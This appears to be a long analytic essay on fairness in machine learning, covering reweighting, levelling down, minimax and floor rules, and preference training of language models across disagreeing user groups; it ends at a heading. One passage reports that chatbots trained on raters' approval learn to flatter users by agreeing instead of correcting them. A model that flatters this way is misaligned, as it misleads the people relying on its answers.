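Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighting on simulated patients. In one set of simulations, 20% of patients belonged to a minority in which 13.5% had the illness, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting counted each sick minority patient's record as about 0.79 of a record and each sick majority patient's as about 1.07. The trained models therefore underestimated the minority's risk. The share of minority cases they missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the two groups' shares of missed cases narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more minority cases and the rest from finding more majority cases. Overall accuracy barely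 changed, and the pattern held for six types of model.

The simulated records were accurate, but real records may not be. If doctors screen minority women less often for postpartum depression, the records will undercount their cases and make them look healthier than they are. Reweighting might then correct part of the bias. The reweighting formula is the same whether or not the records are accurate, so a developer has to find out how the records were made before she can tell whether reweighting will help.

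### The levelling-down objection

Parfit raised the original objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. People who hold this view seem committed to saying that blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect, since it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people. Most people struggle to think of any way in which it would be better.

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues against three common fairness measures, using invented cases in which software tells malignant tumours from benign ones. Untreated malignant tumours kill, and treatment has severe side effects. One measure requires the software to flag the same share of tumours as malignant in each group. But if half of the majority's tumours are malignant and only a fifth of the minority's are, perfectly accurate software will flag the groups at different rates,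 and a hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people.

Another measure requires equal accuracy. Suppose the software is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the second figure. The hospital can reach equality only by misdiagnosing more of the majority. The last measure requires the same mix of false alarms and missed tumours in each group. Thomsen supposes that untreated tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients, and that the majority gets more of the false alarms. To even out the mix, the hospital would swap some of the majority's false alarms for missed tumours, which would kill people and benefit no one. He concludes that failing any of the three measures isn't bad in itself, and that when a gap is bad, it is because the system does avoidable harm.

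Thomsen seems right about what fairness measures are worth in themselves, but his account of avoidable harm is too generous to developers. He says a system doesn't harm a group through its higher error rate if the limits of the developers' data make that rate unavoidable. Yet developers often choose which data to collect. A company that trained its software at two hospitals with almost no minority patients could call the resulting errors unavoidable, even though it could have collected data at a third hospital. A gap in error rates is a good reason to ask whether the developers could have collected better data, even though closing the gap is a poor goal.

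Some committed egalitarians might accept levelling down, since they say it makes things better in one respect. Thomsen answers that egalitarians care about how equally people's whole lives go, and error rates often have little to do with that. The fairness measures also treat worsening the service for a poor group the same as worsening it for a rich one, whereas an egalitarian would see a large difference. Ionescu and colleagues' simulations show the problem, because the group that reweighting made worse off was the sicker minority.

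In 2023, the philosopher Sune Holm offered another defence of equal error rates. He interprets its supporters as deontic egalitarians, who hold that people have a duty to distribute certain things equally but don't claim that an equal outcome is better in itself. Parfit's example of universal blindness doesn't refute them, because they don't claim that it would be an improvement. But they still have to explain why a hospital would owe minority patients a duty that it could fulfil by harming other patients without helping the minority patients at all.

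### Equality in how people stand to one another

The most promising explanation comes from relational egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that justice is about people relating to each other as equals. On this view, an unequal distribution is objectionable when it lets some people dominate others or look down on them.

In a hypothetical office, face-recognition gates open for nearly all the white employees but often fail for their Black colleagues, who then have to show a card at a guard's desk. The engineers can't fix the gates this year, so the company switches them off and everyone shows a card. White employees lose a few seconds a day, and Black employees take as long to get in as before. Measured by time alone, this is levelling down. It still seems a good decision, because the company no longer sorts its staff by race every morning.

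An opponent can reply that the Black employees do gain, since the daily embarrassment was a harm, and that the company therefore did not level down. Thomsen argues similarly. He imagines a hospital that diagnoses the majority with software and the minority by coin toss. When people find out, minority patients will feel humiliated, and others may take the policy as evidence that these patients matter less. He counts both effects as harms, and thinks developers have reason to move towards equality until the gains are smaller than other losses, such as lower accuracy.

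So the two sides often agree about what to do. They also agree that the effect of levelling down on relations between people can count against it. Mittelstadt and colleagues include stigma, loss of solidarity and unequal concern among the harms it causes. A man who learned that his hospital had stopped flagging his tumour in order to improve a statistic would be unlikely to feel that the hospital regarded him as an equal.

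O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we must explain the different ways inequality can be bad before we can say where principles of equality apply. At the office, the inequality is bad because it marks some employees as lesser. In the cancer example, it is bad mainly because minority patients die of tumours that doctors could have caught, and missing more of the majority's tumours would not prevent those deaths.

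A relational egalitarian might still object to a hidden inequality, such as a hospital that secretly diagnoses minority patients by tossing a coin. But the hospital is wrong because it takes less care over some patients than over others. It would still be careless about the minority if it started misdiagnosing the majority as well. The relational view therefore supports equal effort, such as spending more on scans from minority patients, much more clearly than it supports equal error rates.

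### How minimax training works

Minimax training gives a developer no reason to make a well-served group worse off unless that helps a worse-served one. Martinez and colleagues proposed it for classification. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm and a proof that, under certain conditions, the algorithm finds the minimax solution.

The algorithm starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population. It then trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' error rates, measures each group's error rate, and raises the weights:

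new weight = old weight × e^(step size × group error rate)

Then it trains another model with the new weights, and so on. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the population, the first model's error rates are 0.10 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, and the step size is 1:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Multiplier | e^0.10 ≈ 1.105 | e^0.30 ≈ 1.350 |
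| Weight after multiplying | 0.995 | 0.135 |
| Weight after rescaling so that the two add up to 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The first round is the same as ordinary training because each group's weight equals its share of the population, so every person counts equally. After one update, each member of the minority counts about 1.22 times as much as each member of the majority. If the error rates never changed, the two groups would have equal weights after eleven rounds, and each member of the minority would count nine times as much. In practice, the minority's error usually falls as its weight rises, while the majority's error usually increases.

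Once the highest error rate is as low as possible, two or more groups usually share it. If only one group had that rate, the developer could generally lower it a little further by raising another group's rate. The remaining groups can keep lower rates, which is the main difference from an equal-error rule.

The finished system picks one of the models from all the rounds at random each time it makes a prediction, so two loan applicants with identical records could get different answers. The low error rates are averages over these random choices, and an applicant turned down because of an unlucky draw has an obvious complaint.

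According to the proof, (ln K) ÷ (2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest error among K groups within ε of its lowest possible value. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds, which is manageable if a model trains in a second. The proof also assumes that every round finds the best possible model for the current weights. That holds for linear regression but generally fails for yes-or-no predictions, where programs minimise a smoother stand-in for the number of errors. Diana and colleagues describe their method as a principled heuristic in such cases.

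### Minimax against equal errors

In principle, no group has a higher error rate under minimax than under equal errors. Minimax makes the highest group error as low as possible, so if a system can have an error rate of 0.35 for every group, no group's error under minimax will be above 0.35. In a test on data from Seoul's public bicycles, with the four seasons as the groups, forcing the errors to be equal raised the error for winter and autumn and did not lower it for spring or summer.

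The best-known comparison uses the COMPAS data, arrest records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to investigate software that scores defendants' risk. Diana and colleagues trained models on 4,904 of these records to predict who would be rearrested within two years, and compared groups defined by both race and sex. Under minimax training, the highest group error was about 0.325 and the lowest about 0.295. Under an algorithm that equalised errors, every group's error was between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group did worse, including the one that equalising errors should have helped.

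The comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers measured errors on the same records they had used for training, so the figures are weak evidence about new defendants. They also explain that anyone can turn a minimax solution into an equal-error one by deliberately adding mistakes for the better-served groups. That would have left every group at about 0.325, so the further rise to 0.38 must come from the particular algorithm and the simple models it had to choose from. The result is still useful evidence of what a developer might get from an ordinary equal-error tool.

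### Capping one kind of error

In criminal justice, someone may lose their freedom because of a false positive. Minimising the highest false positive rate is pointless on its own, because a system that flags nobody has a rate of zero. Diana and colleagues instead set a cap on every group's false positive rate and then minimised overall error. Their algorithm gives a group extra weight when its rate is above the cap and reduces that weight when its rate is below the cap.

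With no cap on false positive rates, the worst-served group in the COMPAS data had a rate of about 0.37. A cap of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, only about five points better than the 0.44 with a cap of zero, which is roughly what a court would get by predicting that nobody will be rearrested.

Nearly all the system's remaining errors were missed rearrests. If about 44% of the people were rearrested, false positives could account for no more than 3 of its 39 errors per 100 people. At least 36 were therefore people it failed to flag, or about four-fifths of those who were rearrested. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A court that jails people because they were flagged has good reason to set a low cap on false positives, while a charity that uses flags to offer help with housing would be foolish to set one.

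### Setting a minimum for every group

A cap on errors is a floor rule applied to groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such rules, which they call minimum rate constraints, as a general alternative to equal error rates. The developer decides which harm matters in that setting, sets the lowest acceptable rate for every group, and picks the best system that meets it.

Suppose the hospital requires the software to find at least 85% of each group's cancers. It already finds 90% of the majority's, so nothing needs to change for that group. It has to go from finding 70% of the minority's cancers to 85%, which at the earlier rate means flagging 150 more patients to find 15 more cancers, a net rise of 120 errors. Missing more of the majority's cancers would not help the hospital meet the requirement, so levelling down no longer avoids any errors.

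The idea has been tested on Adult, a standard set of American census records used to train systems to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the minimum required for each group, using the same data, reduced overall accuracy somewhat. A developer can show this loss to the people who set the minimum. The level they choose is as hard to justify as any other floor. A requirement of 70% would have done nothing for the minority, and 99% might be out of reach.

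The other difficulty is limited capacity. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) points out that most fairness tools ignore such limits, although organisations routinely enforce them by changing the threshold. Suppose the hospital's specialists can't see any more patients, so the 150 extra minority patients displace 150 majority patients. If those displaced are the ones the software was least sure about, 62.5% of whom have cancer, the hospital misses about 94 cancers in the majority to find 15 in the minority. Few people who support priority for the worst-off would accept that exchange. The hospital should therefore decide on the minimum and the budget for 150 more appointments together.

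### Groups that are hard to predict

Some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', whatever the developer does. Suppose a lender predicts which customers will miss a payment, and that a simple default guess is wrong about 30% of salaried workers and 40% of freelancers. A model built only for salaried workers could bring their rate down to 10%. A model built only for freelancers could manage just 35%, because their income is irregular. The lender has to use one model for everyone and has two candidates:

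| | Salaried workers | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Default guess | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best possible for that group | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Model X | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Model Y | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Minimax training prefers model Y, which cuts the highest error from 0.38 to 0.36 and raises the salaried workers' error by 11 points. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose comparing the share of the possible improvement that each group gets:

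relative improvement = (error of the default guess − error of the model) ÷ (error of the default guess − lowest error possible for the group)

Model X gives salaried workers 75% of their possible improvement and freelancers 40%, while Model Y gives salaried workers 20% and freelancers 80%. Han and colleagues would choose the model with the higher minimum, which is X. The rule comes from bargaining theory, where it gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. It also guarantees that no group does worse than with the default guess.

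In their example with real data, they used a 2018 census survey to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. They compared their rule, relative improvement, with minimax regret, which minimises the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group. Under minimax regret, non-white workers got 82% of their possible improvement over guessing the average income, while white workers got −74%, meaning that the model was worse for them than that guess. Under relative improvement, both groups got 57%.

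The new rule's advantage is less clear than the percentages make it look, because non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain as white workers. If the most a white worker could gain on average is 1 unit, moving from minimax regret to relative improvement gives each white worker about 1.3 units and takes about 2.5 from each non-white worker. White workers are a large majority in North Dakota, so the move increases the total gain. But if non-white workers are worse off and better predictions are good for workers, someone who gives the worst-off strong priority might well choose the model that Han and colleagues reject. In a bargain, a party's claim depends on what it stands to gain, not on how badly off it was to begin with.

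Relative improvement is most useful for showing when minimax has stopped helping. If the worst-served group already gets nearly all the improvement it can, giving it more weight will mostly harm other people. The developer then needs a different model, different data or a different way of making the decision.

### When better data helps more than reweighting

Giving fifty people nine times the weight makes the model fit those fifty more closely, including their accidental peculiarities, but adds no information about others in their group. Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a system's highest group error on its training records and on new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of that size, so a developer needs about four times as many records from that group to halve it.

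Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a planner who has chosen how much weight to give each of two groups but has only limited data. The lack of data may barely change the total weighted error and still raise one group's error while lowering the other's. The planner then gets a model that suits different weights. For example, she might count errors on minority patients double but end up with a model she would have chosen if she had counted all patients' errors equally.

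They also work out how to divide a budget for new records between the groups. If the planner already knows how the groups' characteristics vary, as a lender does from its applications, she should collect more outcomes from a group when her objective gives it more weight or its outcomes are noisier. If she doesn't know this and the same characteristics predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, she should collect similar numbers of records from each. The main results are mathematical and concern linear models with two groups, although a similar pattern appears in an extension to logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions.

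More records don't help if they measure the wrong thing. If the makers of the American hospital's system had reweighted its cost records, it would still have predicted cost instead of illness. The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy in that case came from measuring accuracy against cost.

### Trading an organisation's goals against priority

Even when a system is designed to predict the right outcome and has good data, a trade-off between goals may remain. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) works out the frontier between an organisation's own goals, such as a bank's profits, and fairness to the people it makes decisions about. Its definition of fairness is based on how each decision affects a person, not on whether the prediction was correct, and is broad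 enough to include maximin, prioritarian and floor rules for groups.

They prove that the best trade-offs always have the same form, in which the organisation estimates each person's probability of the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and applies a separate threshold to each group. This holds whatever technique the developer uses, so a court in a discrimination case could use the frontier as a benchmark to judge whether a bank could have earned as much with less inequality. American lenders may have trouble using separate thresholds, because lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding different models for different groups, as Fallah and colleagues note. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a training method arrived at separate thresholds without access to group membership, so banning the use of that data doesn't necessarily prevent the practice.

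In some of the best trade-offs, the bank perversely prefers people who are less likely to repay. Suppose the bank gains 1 point from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default. As in the earlier example of harmful loans, a borrower gains 10 points by repaying and loses 30 by defaulting. To equalise the average benefit to two groups, the bank lowers the average of the group that benefits more.

The bank's cheapest first step toward equality is to make bad loans to the better-off group. Lending to someone with a 45% chance of repaying costs the bank only 0.1 points on average, while the borrower loses 12. If that isn't enough, the bank can refuse good applicants, starting with the safest. Refusing one person with a 95% chance of repaying lowers the group's expected benefit by 8 points and costs the bank 0.9. Getting the same reduction from people with an 80% chance would mean refusing four of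 them, which would cost the bank 2.4 points. The bank therefore achieves equality at the lowest cost by lending to people whom loans hurt on average and refusing those whom loans would help most. Maximin gives the bank no reason to do either, since lowering the better-off group's benefit can't raise the worse-off group's.

Error rates can leave out most of what happens to people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with real outcomes, and that critics should examine the organisations that use them. Suppose the cancer software is improved until it finds 90% of tumours in both groups, and the hospital tells the patients it flags by post. If minority patients move house more often, more of them will never get the letter, and a developer who checks only the software's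 error rates will not see the problem.

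## Training language models when groups of users disagree

Software that looks for cancer has a right answer to aim for, because a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but a chatbot often has none. Two people who ask it the same question may want different answers, and the developer can find out which is better only by asking people.

### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI labs use it. A developer starts with a model that can already produce text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same questions, and people the developer recruits, known as annotators, pick the better answer in each pair. Next, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts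 for the annotators' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

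This method assumes that one set of scores fits everyone. Suppose 80% of the customers who use a pension company's chatbot prefer a full explanation (answer X) and 20% prefer two lines (answer Z). Answer Y is a short summary followed by the main details. The scores show how much each group likes each answer.

| | The 80% | The 20% | Average over everyone | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
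| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average favours X, while maximin favours Y. If the annotators resemble the customers and always pick the answer they like better, X wins 80% of its comparisons with Y and with Z, and the chatbot learns to give nearly everyone X. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that fitting one reward model to pooled choices amounts to averaging the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group supplies. The developer never has to choose these weights, which depend on whom it happened to recruit. If people who like short answers make up 20% of the customers but 2% of the annotators, their weight is 2%.

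### Does pooling at least give the best average?

Suppose the majority likes Y almost as much as X, and scores it 0.95 instead of 0.7. Y now has the higher average score, 0.88 against 0.80. But 80% of annotators still pick X over Y, because they still slightly prefer it and a comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is.

Real choices are less consistent than this, which helps because someone who barely prefers X will often pick Y, so the share of people who pick each answer gives some information about how strongly they feel. Researchers model this consistency with a number, β, which multiplies the difference between two scores before it goes into the formula. With β at 5, the majority picks X over Y 56% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, so X wins only 46% of comparisons and the pooled reward model correctly scores Y higher. With β at 20, choices follow preferences more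 reliably, X wins 58%, and the model incorrectly scores X higher.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss as a method's distortion, which is the best average satisfaction any model could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. They prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half of β when β is large. At a β of 5 the limit is about 2.5, so even the best method could deliver only 40% of the achievable average. RLHF could do far worse, because its distortion grows exponentially with β once the model has to stay close to its starting point.

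*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. If the two match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant. Otherwise, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The proof covers a version of RLHF that caps the scores, and it assumes people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

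This helps anyone who wants the highest average, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but it doesn't help the minority. In the table above, a chatbot that always gives X has a distortion of 1, the best possible score, although the 20% get nothing they like.

### Training for the lowest-scoring group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF for this problem. Their algorithm sorts annotators into groups without using group labels. It fits a reward model to each group, moves each annotator to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats. The developer then trains the language model to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible, which leads to Y in the example.

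They also proved that a pooled model must serve a group less well than a model built for that group alone. The minimum shortfall is larger when the group's preferences are more unusual, and it is proportional to 1 minus the group's share of the feedback. Other things being equal, it is four times as large for a 20% group as for an 80% group. They call this an impossibility result, but any single model falls short for someone when groups want incompatible things, and even Y is neither group's favourite.

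In the small-scale test of MaxMin-RLHF, the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked concise ones. A small model trained on the pooled preferences wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority better. However, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated that set-up with smaller minorities and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results approached the majority's. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a tiny group gets an unreliable one. Maximin then trains the language model to satisfy inaccurate estimates of that group's preferences.

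Their remedy uses the fact that groups agree about many things. The reward model has a shared layer, which learns from everyone's comparisons, and a small separate part for each group. The researchers tested it on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the majority wanted short solutions, the minority wanted step-by-step ones, and both cared somewhat about the right answer. These are the minority's average scores:

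| Minority's share | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the minority's true scores would have given 0.808 for the reviews and 0.415 for the maths. The shared layer helped most when the minority was small, but in maths the older method did better at 15% and 20%, probably because the minority then supplied enough comparisons and sharing the layer mixed in the majority's preference for brevity. The 20% threshold is a rough guide at best, since MaxMin did better in maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% one. The preferences also came from formulas, not people.

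Optimising for the lowest-scoring group can be a poor way to help it. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a model to match answers to international opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. They compared several ways of combining the countries' scores, including an adaptive scheme that gives more weight to countries the model has matched badly so far. *APPA* (2026) reports that on these surveys adaptive weighting raised the worst-matched group's score from 0.66–0.72 before training to 0.81–0.84. Training directly on the minimum consistently left that group with a lower score than adaptive weighting did. One likely reason is that Srewa and colleagues' minimum rule takes the lowest score separately for each question. Training therefore favours the country with the lowest score on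 that question, which may not be the country the model serves worst overall.

### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Maximin requires knowing which group's score is lower, and comparisons can't show this. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to all of a group's scores doesn't change the group's predicted choices. Mukherjee and colleagues note this problem in the 2026 version of their paper and address it by assuming a particular form for the scores.

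In the pension example, if the minority's scores are all 1 point lower, they become −1, −0.4 and 0 for X, Y and Z, and maximin picks Z. If they are all 1 point higher, maximin picks X. The annotators' choices fit the original scores and both shifted sets equally well, so maximin could pick any of the three answers.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid much of the computation and instability of MaxMin-RLHF by combining models already trained for each group, without further reinforcement learning. They warn that without a common scale, one low-scoring group can determine the outcome, so they adjust each group's scores according to how the group would rate the starting model's answers. This puts the groups on a common scale, but every group starts from roughly the same point on it, however badly the starting model serves that group. Maximin then helps the group that has gained least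 from training. That group may not be the one with the worst answers, and gaining least is an even poorer guide to who has the worst life.

### Giving different users different answers

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it gave X to the 80% and Z to the 20%, everyone would score 1.0, a good result under both the plain sum and maximin. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that training with one fixed set of weights concentrates the model on answers that suit those weights and discards answers that another user would have wanted. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping a varied set of answers and choosing among them once the user's aims are known. The paper compares fixed-weight training with an idealised system that always chooses correctly.

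In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present an algorithm that learns from only one comparison per user. It gives every group in a list the same worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. Groups may overlap, so an older woman who works from home can count in three of them. The guarantee compares each group's result with that of the best single mix of answers for that group. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite, the group can get close to its best possible result.

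The proof assumes that the developer specifies the groups beforehand and knows which ones each user belongs to, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The developer needs roughly 20 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same precision for a group with 1% of users as for a group with 20%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. They simulated the comparisons from the ratings and checked the results against other people's ratings. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that looks for the mix of coffees that no other mix beats in pairwise votes. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random coffees than with a method that learned the preferences of the population as a whole. In a second test, a language model rated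 six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. Random answers did much worse in this test (1.74, against 1.07 for the new method), partly because two of the six were wrong.

Adapting to the user is clearly the best approach for matters of taste, such as the length of an answer about pensions. But it requires information that new users haven't supplied and others may not want to give. It also can't settle cases where everyone must share one output, such as a rule for which posts a website removes.

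### Influence in proportion to size

One way to handle shared outputs is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a population split almost evenly between two answers. If 50.1% prefer one, standard training without a penalty for changing the model produces a model that always gives that answer, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result. Under proportional influence, the model would give each answer about half the time.

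In the pension example, customers would get X 80% of the time and Z 20% of the time. The majority would average 0.8 and the minority 0.2, for an overall average of 0.68. Giving everyone Y would produce the same overall average but raise the minority's average from 0.2 to 0.6, so anyone who gives the worse-served group even slightly more weight should prefer Y. Kim and colleagues' measure of proportionality counts only each group's favourite answer, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice scores nothing.

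Proportional influence has two advantages over maximin. It doesn't require comparing one group's scores with another's, so it avoids the problem of scale. It also limits what a group can gain by exaggerating. Under maximin, the 20% could get Z by claiming to hate both other answers, whereas under exact proportionality they could never raise the chance of Z above 20%.

Developers can't achieve exact proportionality from comparison data alone, because populations with different group sizes can produce the same data. Kim and colleagues' algorithm works out which group sizes fit the data and guarantees each group's favourite at least some fraction of its fair share. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which makes it easier to use than most alternatives. But choosing answers by lottery suits questions of taste or politics much better than questions about drug doses.

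### A minimum that preferences cannot override

All these methods aim to satisfy people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong target because people often reward answers that are bad for them. People rating a chatbot's answers tend to prefer agreement to correction, so training on their approval produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan propose training AI to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and letting it adapt to different values only within those limits. For example, a chatbot could draft a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial, however many users wanted one.

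This sets a minimum for the system's conduct, whereas a floor rule sets one for people's well-being. It can still protect badly off people, since they have the most to lose from a confident wrong answer about a benefit claim. X, Y and Z could all meet this minimum by being accurate and honest, so a developer still needs one of the other rules to choose among them.

Lawfulness is the weakest of the three limits. In a country that criminalises homosexuality, it might stop a chatbot from helping gay users, who may be among the worst-off people there. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness mainly as refusing to help with things like bribery and fabricated evidence, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. That narrower definition seems right, though someone still has to decide which laws are unjust.

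### Unusual preferences and disadvantage

A person can accept priority for the worst-off and still see no reason for MaxMin-RLHF, because an unusual preference is not a disadvantage. The minority in the film-review test like short reviews, and the 20% in the pension example might be busy executives. In the harvesting studies by Weidinger and colleagues, everyone could see who had the fewest trees, but a reward model contains no information about income, health or housing.

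Disadvantaged people may also have the same preferences as other people. A poor customer asking about her pension probably wants the same thing as a rich one, a correct answer she can understand. A method that groups annotators by preference would put the two together, and a developer who wanted to favour the poorer one would need other information.

A minority may also want something harmful. Suppose 20% of annotators enjoy answers that mock immigrants, and that Z is now such an answer, X is respectful, and Y is respectful except for one sneer. With the same scores as before, maximin picks Y, so everyone gets the sneer to avoid dissatisfying a fifth of the annotators. The immigrants' interests count only if they are among the annotators, and even then the algorithm may put them in the 80%, whose score for Y is fairly high, at 0.7. Fixed limits would exclude some of these answers, but a cruel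 answer can still be accurate, honest and legal.

A developer who uses maximin needs a separate reason to think the lowest-scoring group is badly off, and another to think that what the group wants is acceptable.

### Users whom the model serves badly

The case for putting the worst-off first is much stronger when some people get worse answers than others to the same question. In *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes reporting by Rina Chandran in *Rest of World* on Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Nobody prefers these translations, so the problem is not a conflict of tastes.

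Safety filters can fail in the same way. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes developers in poorer countries who use models with safety filters designed in English and tested on languages with plenty of data. Their users write in languages with little data, or mix two languages in one message, as many people who speak both Hindi and English do.

Sometimes groups with unusual preferences are also poorly served. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a developer of language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English speakers writes that most preference training relies on Western annotators. The developer reports that what systems learn about mental distress from Western data is often systematically wrong for West Africa. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it describes a group that is served worse because it differs from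 the majority. More annotators from these communities would help systems represent their preferences and serve them better.

Maximin can't make up for missing annotators. If no annotator writes in Tigrinya, its speakers don't form a group in the data, and the rule will help the lowest-scoring group among those represented. Reweighting existing comparisons doesn't help either. In preference training, annotators usually choose between answers the model has written, so if the model can't write a correct medical sentence in Tigrinya, they can only pick the less dangerous mistake.

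Some Tigrinya speakers are well off, and some, such as bilingual doctors, can switch to English. Those who can't are likely to be poorer and may have no doctor nearby to correct the chatbot's mistakes. Putting them first mostly means paying for Tigrinya texts, translators and medical reviewers. A company that counts everyone equally might spend the same money on a small improvement for its English-speaking users, because there are many more of them.

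## Checking whether the worst-off gained

A company that pays for better Tigrinya translations can easily check whether its chatbot makes fewer mistakes in Tigrinya, but fewer mistakes may not make the poorest Tigrinya speakers better off. That is harder to check, because the chatbot is only one of many systems they deal with, and some effects take years to appear.

### Adding up separate systems

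Suppose two groups use the same health service and the same credit system, and researchers have scored how well each system serves them:

| | Health | Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Group B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The health service has enough money to raise one group's health score by 2 points. If it applies maximin to its own records, it helps A, whose health is worse. A's total rises to 13, while B, the worst-off group in society, stays at 9. Helping B instead would have brought both groups to 11.

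This assumes that a point of health is worth the same as a point of credit. If a point of health is worth more than about 1.7 points of credit, group A is worse off overall and the service chose correctly. Many people would say that a good credit rating does little to make up for terrible health. But medical records alone can't show the service which group is worse off, because it also has to know how its patients are doing outside of health.

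Knowing everyone's total isn't always enough either. Suppose a city runs two programmes for groups C and D, one after the other, and each programme comes in an equal and an unequal version:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| First programme, equal | 4 | 4 |
| First programme, unequal | 3 | 8 |
| Second programme, equal | 4 | 4 |
| Second programme, unequal | 9 | 3 |

Maximin picks the equal version both times, so each group ends up with 8, while the two unequal versions together would have given C 12 and D 11. An official who keeps a running total makes the same mistake. After the equal first programme, she compares totals of 8 and 8 with totals of 13 and 7, and chooses the equal version again. She would have had to decide on both programmes together to see that the unequal versions gave each group a small loss in one and a large gain in the other.

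Ulrik Franke's *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024) argues that following the difference principle locally doesn't make a society fair. A published reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), makes the same point. Some other standards are met overall when they are met in each place. For example, if every public office gives everyone a fair hearing, then everyone gets a fair hearing from public offices.

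How much this matters depends on whether the same people keep losing. If ten unrelated systems each make random mistakes, most people's good and bad luck roughly even out. But systems often share information. A missed loan payment lowers a credit score, which a landlord and an insurer may look up, so after one piece of bad luck someone can be refused a flat as well as a loan.

### Is an algorithm a social institution?

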